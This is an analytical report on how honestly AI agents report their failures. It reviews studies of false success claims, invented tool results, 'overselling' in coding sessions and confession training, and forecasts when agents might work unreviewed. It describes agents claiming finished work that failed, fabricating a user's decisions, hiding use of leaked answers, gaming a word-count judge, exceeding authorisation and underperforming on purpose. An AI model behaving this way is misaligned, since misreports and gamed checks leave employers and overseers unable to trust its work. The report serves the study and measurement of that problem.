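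User pressure may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that models report failures when a tool returns an error. A fifth of Zhu and colleagues' tasks were neutral. In the others, the user expected a particular answer, stressed urgency, forced a choice or asked the agent to conceal the failure. For the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85 percent when the user forced a choice and close to zero in the neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. Their overall rate was 28.5 percent, which implies a rate of roughly 55 percent when the user asked for concealment.

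The average therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included. The rate could be much lower for an employer whose customers rarely demand a yes or no, and higher for one whose managers insist on a completed checklist. Each kind of pressure came with different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the difference in rates.

Telling the models not to claim anything they hadn't observed cut false successes to 9.3 percent. The researchers also tested an "evidence contract", which required every response to fill in four fields:

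- the status of the task
- the evidence for that status
- any limitation
- the next action

The contract cut the rate to 0.8 percent, and no model exceeded 2 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34 percent under ordinary instructions to zero. The share of responses that markers rated useful also rose, from 74.9 to 98.8 percent, because suggesting that the user upload the file again helped more than inventing a summary of it.

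The markers could probably tell from the layout which responses used the contract, and Zhu and colleagues don't report whether a second marker would have agreed. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a drop from 22.8 to 0.8 percent, but they make the exact figures less certain.

Both studies of failed tools tested only tools that failed, so neither can show how often its remedy causes false alarms. A model that reported every task as a failure would have done very well in both. Suppose tools fail on 2 percent of support replies, each misreported failure costs $50, and the status line works as well as it did in the main test. The line would cost more than it saved if it led the agent to falsely report a failure on more than about 2.4 percent of the replies for which the tool worked.

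### Coding agents in everyday use

Studies of real work avoid artificial failures, but researchers must then judge from the record what went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, examined coding sessions for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work seem more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. An AI judge found some overselling in 34.7 percent of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 5.7 percent of 3,627 sessions from the lab's own work. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8 percent of the public sessions and 0.1 percent of the lab's own.

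These are shares of all sessions, including successful ones. If one public session in five contained a failure, severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions would be about 9 percent of failures. Transluce doesn't report how many sessions contained a failure, so q can't be calculated from its results.

Most of the overselling did little harm. In one case, an agent added a link to a web page and listed it under "Verified working", although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. The claim may well have been true, and the user could check it quickly. An overselling rate of 34.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that a third of sessions ended in a hidden error.

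Transluce rated overselling as severe only if it had serious consequences or was flagrant, and it excluded honest mistakes. In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to collect a user's decisions. All sixteen answers came back blank, but the agent recorded a specific choice for each question and saved the choices in a file for other agents to follow. The user noticed only when the agent presented a summary of decisions the user had never made.

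The severe rate probably underestimates how often misreports do damage. It excludes honest mistakes, which can also cause large losses, and the judge rated a case severe only if the transcript proved that it was. A second AI model then challenged each severe rating, which removed false accusations but couldn't find cases the judge had missed. Transluce used a newer judge than those in Advani's tests and gave it detailed rules, so Advani's low scores don't directly apply to it.

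Transluce doesn't establish why its own sessions had so much less overselling. Differences in users, tasks or models may have contributed. A company that adopts a coding agent can't assume either rate will apply to its own staff.

### Dishonest summaries of failed work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a more controlled test of coding reports. Testers gave the model a record of coding work, presented as its own, that showed clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features. They then asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seemed to have done a great job. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures.

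Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarised the results, reports that the rate was 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic chose records in which the model that did the original work had misled the user, so the figures don't show how often these models misreport ordinary failures. Still, the fall from 65 to about 4 percent on the same test is a large improvement. Anthropic cautions that the records were shorter than similar ones it has seen in real use.

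Mythos 5 did less well when testers asked it to run code or query a database without giving it the tools. It invented the results in 13 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.8. An agent can therefore accurately report failing tests and still invent results from a tool it doesn't have.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it completed a task, but more willing than recent Claude models to state falsehoods when it is instructed to and the harm seems low. The card's contents don't list the code-summary test, so there is no newer figure to compare with Fable 5's 4.6 percent.

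### Not knowing, not checking and not saying

Much of the variation in these rates comes from differences in what researchers counted:

| Source | Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | 45–48% | Failed conversations |
| Advani, telecom | 3% | Failed conversations |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% | Failed runs in which the agent recorded a result |
| Sethi and colleagues | 10–25% | Requests for which the tool returned nothing usable |
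| Zhu and colleagues | 22.8% | Tasks with a visible failure, most with pressure from the user |
| Transluce, severe cases | 1.8% and 0.1% | All coding sessions, successful or not |
| Digital Applied, on Fable 5 | 4.6% | Failed coding work chosen because a model had misreported it |

The rest of the variation probably reflects differences in the agents' situations. An agent may misreport a failure because it doesn't know about it, hasn't checked, or has the evidence and leaves it out. Each cause needs a different remedy.

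An agent can't detect a failure if nothing it has seen reveals one. If it misunderstands a refund policy and pays the wrong amount, the payment system will still return a normal confirmation. Its report of success is wrong but not dishonest, so telling it to be more honest won't help. It needs better information or an outside check, such as a customer who can say that their phone still doesn't work.

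In other cases, the agent could find the evidence but doesn't look for it or doesn't use it. AppWorld agents often recorded success after only reading data, even when the task required changing it. On the easiest tasks, they made an average of 23 app calls before falsely recording success and 37 before correctly recording failure. The agent could also have noticed the blank answers in the planning tool and the "ok" messages without a value. Companies can reduce these failures by having tools return clear errors and requiring the agent to cite evidence for each claim.

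An agent can also have clear evidence of a failure and leave it out of the report, perhaps because of how developers trained it. This happened in the code summaries, in the tasks with forced choices, and in another Anthropic test where agents could come across leaked answers while solving a problem. Even when instructed to report such leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it saw one. When testers asked directly, Claude models admitted seeing the leaks in the vast majority of cases, so an employer could end every task by asking the agent whether anything failed.

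It is often hard to tell whether an agent ignored a failure or missed it, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two. An agent that admits the failure when asked may have noticed it only because the question prompted it to reread its record.

An employer can measure the reporting rate without resolving that question, by planting failures and counting how many the agent reports. If an agent reports all of 60 independent planted failures, the rule of three puts the share it fails to report below 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The planted failures need to include wrong results with a normal confirmation, missing values marked "ok" and plain error messages, in about the proportions found in the job. Almost any agent would look honest on a test with only error messages. The employer should also include tasks on which every tool works, to measure how often the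 agent raises false alarms.

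## Whether reliability and honesty about failure can be separated

Agents succeed more often every year. If they also become more honest about their failures, an employer can wait for better models and get both. If they don't, the employer has to test each new model's reports as well as its work. The answer depends on four questions:

- Do reliability and honesty about failure mean different things?
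- Do they vary independently from one model to another?
- Can training change one without the other?
- Do buyers reward both?

### Different meanings, with some overlap

Reliability and honesty about failure are different qualities, although they overlap. An agent that fails once in a hundred attempts and conceals that failure is dishonest but still useful for a lot of work, whereas one that fails at every task is useless even if it always admits it. Rabanser and colleagues count predictability as part of reliability, and an agent that reports low confidence in a refund that didn't go through is both more predictable and more honest than one that reports high confidence. But if nothing the agent saw revealed the problem, its high confidence isn't dishonest, even though it still makes the agent unpredictable.

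The distinction also depends on how an employer defines success. If the standard for a bug fix includes an accurate list of the tests that still fail, an agent that misreports the tests has failed at the task. That standard is sensible, but the resulting success rate doesn't distinguish agents that write bad code from agents that write bad reports. Measuring the two separately would show an employer which problem an agent has.

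### Models of similar ability guess at very different rates

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without letting them look anything up. A model can answer or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

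guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent in November, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

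General ability can't explain a gap this large. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the firm's overall index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, but Gemini's guessing rate at medium effort was also 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the next lowest rate, 8 percent.

Part of the gap could be arithmetic, because a model's guessing rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its guessing rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its guessing rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.

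Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions avoids this problem, and the gap remains. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of questions correctly and had a net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, of 67, so it got about 12 percent wrong. That implies a guessing rate of about 57 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered fewer questions correctly and had about the same guessing rate, so it also got at least 12 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Argon can't have got more than 4 percent wrong, however few questions it answered correctly.

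An earlier pair of Google models shows even more clearly that the guessing rate can change while accuracy stays the same. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the guessing rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis, both models answered about 55 percent of the questions correctly. The newer model therefore gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

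These tests measure something close to honesty about failure, but not quite the same. A model that gives a wrong date may be mistaken rather than dishonest. An agent at work can also usually look the date up. And declining a question is easier than admitting, after an hour's work, that the result is no good.

### Why older tests made honesty look like ability

Some earlier tests of honesty mostly measured how much a model knew. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues tested for this problem in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one score, then correlated that score with results on safety tests across dozens of models. Many of the safety results correlated strongly with ability, including those on a well-known test of truthfulness. The Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, also correlated strongly with ability, but a purer measure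 of calibration did so much less. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

In 2025, Ren and colleagues released MASK, a test that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. A model that states a false belief it holds counts as honest. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

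Later Claude models show no steady trend on MASK either. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed honest on 95.4 percent of the test, Opus 4.6 on 90.3 percent and Mythos Preview on 95.4 percent. On a set of hard factual questions, Opus 4.6 answered about 41 percent correctly and Mythos Preview about 60 percent.

Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when the company released it in September 2026, and it did worse on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Most of the decline came from low-harm falsehoods that it stated when instructed to. For example, it would assert that the moon landing was faked even though it wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false.

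That is a poor guide to whether the model would hide a failed refund. Anthropic also tested behaviour closer to honesty about failure, and the results differed from test to test:

| What Anthropic measured | Mythos 5.1 compared with earlier Claude models |
|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't | Less often |
| Failing to disclose bad or lazy work | About as often as recent models |
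| Using a leaked answer without telling the user | 70.1 percent of the time, within the range of recent models |
| Declining factual questions | Less often than Mythos 5 |
| Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | More often than recent models |

An agent can therefore become more honest in one respect without improving in another. The model made fewer false claims of completion, but it disclosed lazy work about as often as before. An employer who relied only on the first result would overestimate the agent's candour.

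The added guesses also did not measurably improve the model's net score. Mythos 5.1 gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

### Why scoring without a penalty rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how training can make a model more successful on tests and less honest about what it doesn't know. In the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong right after this stage.

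Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so if two models know the same things, the one that always guesses gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer containing errors.

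A penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance s of being right earns, on average,

s − (1 − s)k

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means

k < s/(1 − s)

To make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above some threshold t, the test should therefore set

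k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. The paper mistakenly prints 2 points for 75 percent.

The right penalty for a wrong answer follows from the job's costs. In the earlier examples, an employer choosing between the agent's finished work and a person should accept a support reply only if its chance of being right was above 87 percent, and a payment only above 99.7 percent. A matching test would deduct about 7 points for a wrong support reply and about 330 for a wrong payment. Artificial Analysis' net score deducts 1 point, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more likely right than wrong. That is a big improvement on no penalty, but a model tuned to it would still make payments when its chance of being right was far below 99.7 percent.

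Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. A model could then guess freely when the threshold is zero and decline to answer when it is high, so the same model could score best in both cases. If the threshold is unstated, a developer has to choose between a model that guesses more and one that declines more often.

The argument shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but not how strongly that incentive affects models. Google sharply cut Gemini's guessing without waiting for the benchmarks to change, so this kind of scoring doesn't make guessing inevitable.

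### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from success. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can admit it without lowering its reward for the answer.

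The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. Like the hidden error rate, this is a share of all cases, not of failures. The same 4.4 percent would mean the model concealed 22 percent of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, and 5.5 percent if it misbehaved in 80 percent.

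In another experiment, they had a model write sentences with exact word counts and deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. Its answers looked more accurate to the judge while becoming less accurate, but its confessions improved until it admitted nearly 100 percent of its failures. This is the most direct evidence that training can separate success from honesty about failure. Honesty rose as success fell during the same training, but employers have more reason to fear a model that succeeds more often and admits fewer of its failures.

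*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model didn't also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but a model that has cheated can easily show how, and the judge can easily check. An honest confession therefore earns more reward than a lie if it convinces the judge more than half the time.

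They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The trained model was more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. On a test of deliberate underperformance, clear confessions appeared to become rarer. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not doing so to avoid scoring too high.

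Critics of this kind of training doubt that it makes models more honest. Even before the training, the model confessed fairly well and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions. The training may therefore have taught it to write more thorough reports rather than to stop lying. In similar experiments, Anthropic gave a model a separate channel for honest statements, which worked no better than training it to be more honest in its ordinary answers.

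This criticism matters a great deal to someone who fears that a future model will deceive people on purpose, but less to an employer, who benefits from a thorough report whatever its cause. Employers have more to fear from the failures that confessions miss. Almost all the misses came from real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake, and rewarding honesty does little to prevent them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the confession's questions honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

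A confession also comes after the answer, so a payment agent might report an error only after it has sent the money. To prevent this, the employer would have to request the confession first and release the payment only if the agent reported no error. OpenAI also describes the experiment as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Greenblatt's argument about seeming to succeed

Ryan Greenblatt argues that ordinary training teaches agents to appear successful. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay from April 2026, Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems.

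Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said no. In another case, the agent reported that the job was done even though a script for setting up computers had printed errors.

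Greenblatt's explanation is that graders can't fully check difficult work during training, so they reward work that looks complete. An agent that skips the part most likely to fail visibly, and doesn't mention it, may score better than one that attempts it and fails. A simple calculation shows why difficulty of checking matters so much. Suppose an agent has failed and can either report the failure, which earns 0, or claim success. A grader recognises the false claim with probability c. If the claim earns 1 point when it goes unnoticed and costs k points when the grader catches it, it earns on average

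(1 − c) − ck

Reporting the failure is the better choice only if

k > (1 − c)/c

This is the same formula as Kalai and colleagues' penalty, except that the chance of a false claim going uncaught replaces the confidence threshold. The penalty needs to be only about 0.05 points if the grader catches 95 percent of false claims, but more than 9 points if it catches 10 percent. Without a penalty, an agent that has failed scores higher on average by claiming success, unless the grader catches every false claim. If the grader sometimes mistakes good work for a false claim, a very large penalty would teach the agent to report failures that didn't happen.

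Greenblatt's evidence for this behaviour is mostly personal experience, along with conversations with other users. Greenblatt says this use is unusual because the agents run for long periods on very hard tasks, and expects much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The essay is therefore good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen in a typical office.

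Greenblatt also made predictions that others can check. Redwood Research gives a chance of about 70 percent that the behaviour will be greatly reduced by April 2027, and about 45 percent that it will be almost completely gone by then. The predictions apply to tasks that are as difficult for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can mark the result, and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work.

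### Whether better models will solve the problem

A more optimistic explanation is that these are failures of ability rather than values, so better models will make fewer of them, and companies that want to sell agents will fix the rest. Some of Greenblatt's own observations support this. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly unfinished than Opus 4.5, and Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), which helps it keep track of long tasks.

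Other observations are harder to explain this way. The agents usually admitted the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked, so they could recognise it but hadn't volunteered it. Opus 4.6 also cheated more than Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's experience, although Greenblatt had started giving it tasks that made cheating easier.

Both explanations predict progress on work that is easy to check, and the evidence supports this. Once a company can measure a fault that customers care about, it can often train the fault away. Newer Claude models, for instance, write far fewer dishonest summaries of failed code. In response to an embarrassing incident, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

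The explanations lead to different predictions about work that is hard to check. If the problem is only ability, agents should become more candid about this work as they get better at it. If training rewards the appearance of success, more capable agents may just get better at looking successful. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful, especially on work that is hard to check.

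Recent experience gives Greenblatt's view some support. Seven months and several model releases after Greenblatt's essay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called the model extremely intelligent but said it pursues what an AI grader would value, which may not be what the user wanted. This is still only another user's impression. Measuring what share of its failures an agent reports would be more convincing, but it is hard to do because someone has to find the failures first.

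AI reviewers don't fully solve this. Greenblatt found that they described simpler work mostly accurately, but agents' write-ups sometimes persuaded them that cheating was a real success. Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviewers tailored to the task eliminated about 80 percent of one problem and about half of another. If developers used such reviewers as graders in training, agents could learn to persuade them more often.

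The optimistic explanation is therefore well supported for tasks with clear tests, such as most bug fixes and refunds. For a market analysis or a research plan, an employer shouldn't assume that a more capable agent will be more forthcoming about its failures.

### What buyers reward

Commercial pressure can make agents more honest only if buyers notice honesty and pay for it. Competition seems to be moving that way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the leading models are now so close in ability that companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra partly as a model that customers could delegate to "with greater confidence".

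Public rankings give little weight to honesty. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, factual accuracy counts for 10 percent of the total and not guessing counts for 5 percent. Most of the rest depends on doing tasks well. One of the firm's separate tests, on legal work, is stricter and gives no credit to a document that contains a significant fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. Such a fabrication therefore lowers the score as much as a failure does, but admitting a failure earns no extra credit.

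How much a buyer gains from honest reporting depends on who bears the loss. At the costs used earlier, an agent that succeeds at 95 percent of support replies and reports half its failures causes an average loss of $1.38 per reply. Raising the success rate to 97 percent would save 55 cents per reply, while raising the reporting rate to 90 percent would save 90 cents. But if customers bear $40 of the $50 loss from each unreported failure, the company would save 15 cents from the higher success rate and only 10 cents from better reporting. It would then pay more for the agent that succeeds more often, even though its customers would be better off with the one that reports more failures.

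Buyers also find success easier to observe. A company can see during a trial how many refunds an agent completes, but it may discover a hidden failure months later or never. Complaints do have some effect. Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on Astra 6.2, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to prioritise making later models nicer to work with. But users who haven't checked an agent's work may find it pleasant to work with even when it falsely claims success.

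### What would count as separation in practice

Reliability and honesty about failure have separated in practice if a new version of an agent succeeds more often than the previous one but doesn't report a larger share of its failures.

An agent can become more reliable and less honest about its failures without leaving an employer worse off. Suppose its success rate rises from 90 to 98 percent. If it used to report 90 percent of its failures, 1 percent of its tasks failed without being reported. The new version could report only half its failures and still have the same rate of hidden errors. The employer would be worse off only if the agent reported less than half of its failures, or if the remaining hidden errors did more harm than the old ones.

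A falling reporting rate doesn't prove that an agent has become less honest. Suppose an agent fails ten times in a hundred attempts. Six failures produce a clear error message, and the agent reports all six. The other four leave no sign, and it reports none, so its reporting rate is 60 percent. If a new version avoids five of the six visible failures, it reports only one of its five remaining failures, or 20 percent. It still reports every failure it can detect, and it still has unreported failures in 4 percent of attempts.

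To find out whether honesty itself has changed, an employer should give both versions the same planted failures, each with evidence the agent can see, and measure success separately on ordinary tasks. If the old version reports 90 percent of the planted failures, detecting a fall to 80 percent takes about 200 planted failures per version. Some should be in work that is hard to check, such as a flawed assumption in a long analysis that an expert has already examined. The agent should write its report without being asked whether something went wrong, because in Greenblatt's experience asking often got an honest answer.

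## Forecasting when agents will meet the thresholds

An employer who knows a task's error tolerance can extend the trend in agents' success rates to estimate when they will be ready to do it alone. METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, so they are a poor guide for most jobs. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected much broader evidence by asking experienced workers to judge AI output in their own occupations.

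### How workers rated AI output

The researchers began with the tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. About 63 percent of tasks passed. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

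Forty-one language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote responses of up to 700 words. They didn't have to open files, use software or talk to anyone, so the study measures something simpler than an agent's work.

The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each read five responses to one example, without being told that AI had written them, and scored from 1 to 9 how a manager would view each response. A score of 4 to 6 meant the response was useful after editing, 7 that it met the minimum standard as it stood, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more, "usable without edits", as a success.

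Across all 60,845 ratings, 60 percent of responses were usable without edits, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's and 27 percent were better. Success varied by job family, O*NET's name for a broad group of occupations:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
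| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The high score for repair work covers only the parts of the job that a model can do in writing, not physical tasks such as replacing a boiler.

These averages include old and small models. On tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models available rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if that pace continues, the best models will reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most tasks by 2030, depending on task length. For work as good as an average employee's, they project 85 to 96 percent.

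### Turning the trend into dates

A success rate can't keep rising by eight percentage points a year, because it would soon pass 100 percent. Forecasters therefore often work with log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

A success rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds grow without limit as success approaches 100 percent. At 60 percent they are 0.405, and at 70 percent they are 0.847. The middle of the second quarter of 2024 and the middle of the third quarter of 2025 are 1.25 years apart, so the yearly gain is

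(0.847 − 0.405)/1.25 ≈ 0.35

If the gain stays at 0.35 a year, the number of years from August 2025 until the models reach a success rate p is

(ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.847)/0.35

For 90 percent, the log-odds are 2.197, so the wait is about 3.9 years and the date is 2029. The table gives the dates for other success rates, including those required in the earlier examples of a support reply and a payment, and shows how the dates change under two reasonable alternatives. The first uses the yearly gain of 0.41 that Mertens and colleagues estimated from the full data on the best models, instead of the rounded 60 and 70 percent. The second keeps the rounded figures but uses a complementary log-log curve, which approaches 100 percent more slowly.

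| Success rate needed | Gain of 0.35 a year | Gain of 0.41 a year | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2029 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 95% | 2031 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 97.2% (support reply) | 2033 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 99% | 2036 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 99.944% (payment) | 2044 | 2041 | 2048 |

These dates illustrate how thresholds and trends combine. They assume a 90-minute task and a trend that never speeds up or slows down. The trend is unlikely to stay that steady for ten years, let alone twenty.

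They still show how much the date depends on the tolerance. When the tolerated error rate is small, halving it adds about 0.69 to the log-odds the agent needs, whatever the starting point. If the agent's log-odds rise by 0.35 a year, that takes about two years. A tolerance ten times smaller takes about six and a half years longer to reach. An employer who underestimates the loss per error by half will expect to remove its reviewers about two years too early, and few employers know their losses that precisely.

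In these forecasts, tasks differ more because of how much error they tolerate than because of how well AI does them. The gap in AI performance between legal work and repair work in the survey equals a little over two years of progress, while the difference in error tolerance between the support reply and the payment equals 11 years.

Honest reporting can also bring the date forward, because the review threshold applies only to errors that the agent doesn't report. If an agent reports half its failures in time, it can answer customers alone at a success rate of 94.4 percent instead of 97.2, which the trend reaches two years sooner. An agent that reported nine in ten of its failures would need a success rate of only 72 percent, which the best models in the survey had almost reached in 2025.

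### What workers counted as a failure

Some of the survey's failures would cost far less than the $50 assumed earlier for an uncaught error. For example, a manager might want to edit a support reply because it sounds cold, but sending it unedited would do little harm. If the average loss were $10, the review threshold would rise from 2.8 to 25 percent, and the trend would have met it in 2026.

Raters may also have underestimated how serious some of the errors were. They judged the finished text, and reviewers in other studies missed many of the errors in AI output, so some responses that looked usable may have contained invented facts.

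The survey also lacks a human comparison, because the raters did not score replies written by their colleagues. A demanding manager might want to edit 20 percent of those replies, in which case AI output could match human work in quality well before it reached 90 percent on this scale.

The survey is better evidence of how fast AI is improving across ordinary office work than of how close it is to any one threshold. An employer who wants to predict when an agent could do a particular task alone should therefore have its own staff grade a few hundred outputs by how much each mistake would have cost.

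### Why longer tasks were only slightly harder

Success falls steeply as tasks get longer in METR's software tests but hardly falls in the worker survey. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08 in METR's data and by 0.27 in the survey. If an agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of a given length, it would succeed on about 34 percent of tasks ten times as long under METR's pattern and about 53 percent under the survey's.

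Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why the survey's curve is flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always get right, but leaving out its shortest tasks reduced the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. The survey's durations are workers' estimates, and errors in them would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Pooling strong and weak models doesn't explain the flatness either, since most individual models also had flat curves.

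A better explanation is that the two kinds of work fail differently. A program may need dozens of steps in sequence to be right, and one bad step breaks it. A training plan or a market summary has fewer such steps, so a weak paragraph makes it worse but not useless. In Mertens and colleagues' mathematical version of this idea, the slope depends on how quickly the number of linked critical steps grows with the length of the task.

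The survey's design probably contributed too. People may spend most of a 20-hour task collecting information, which the prompt supplied in 150 words. The 700-word cap also turned long tasks into short documents, although it seems to have constrained few models, since 84 percent of responses were under 600 words.

Giving an agent smaller jobs can make it reliable if the software pattern holds, but barely helps if the survey's pattern does. METR's software results imply that the best agents already succeed at 97.2 percent of tasks lasting several minutes, which is enough for the support reply. Under the survey's pattern, raising success from 60 to 97.2 percent would require a task several hundred billion times shorter. On the survey's fitted trend, models don't reach 97.2 percent on a task as short as the support reply until 2031.

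### Sudden or gradual adoption

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves" and the flat one "rising tides". Under the steep pattern, agents can quickly go from nearly always failing a task to nearly always completing it, so workers would have little warning. Under the flat pattern, success rates rise slowly on both short and long tasks.

If employers who use agents for the same task tolerate error rates from 1 to 10 percent, then under the survey's trend the most tolerant could drop their reviewers in 2029 and the strictest in 2036. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found in its latest update, an agent's success rate would rise from 90 to 99 percent in about 11 to 17 months, based on the log-logistic curves fitted to METR's data.

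Companies may adopt agents quickly even if the agents improve slowly. A company can start using an unsupervised agent the day it meets the company's error threshold. If many companies rent the same model, handle similar requests and have similar costs, one new release could meet all their thresholds at once. Mertens and colleagues argue that gradual improvement gives governments several years to prepare. That follows for the economy as a whole, where tolerances vary enormously, but call centre staff may have much less time if their employer's threshold is the next to be met.

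### What the forecast leaves out

The newest models in the survey came out in August 2025. Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as an upper bound, because developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power at the same rate and algorithmic progress may be slowing. The evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has not slowed.

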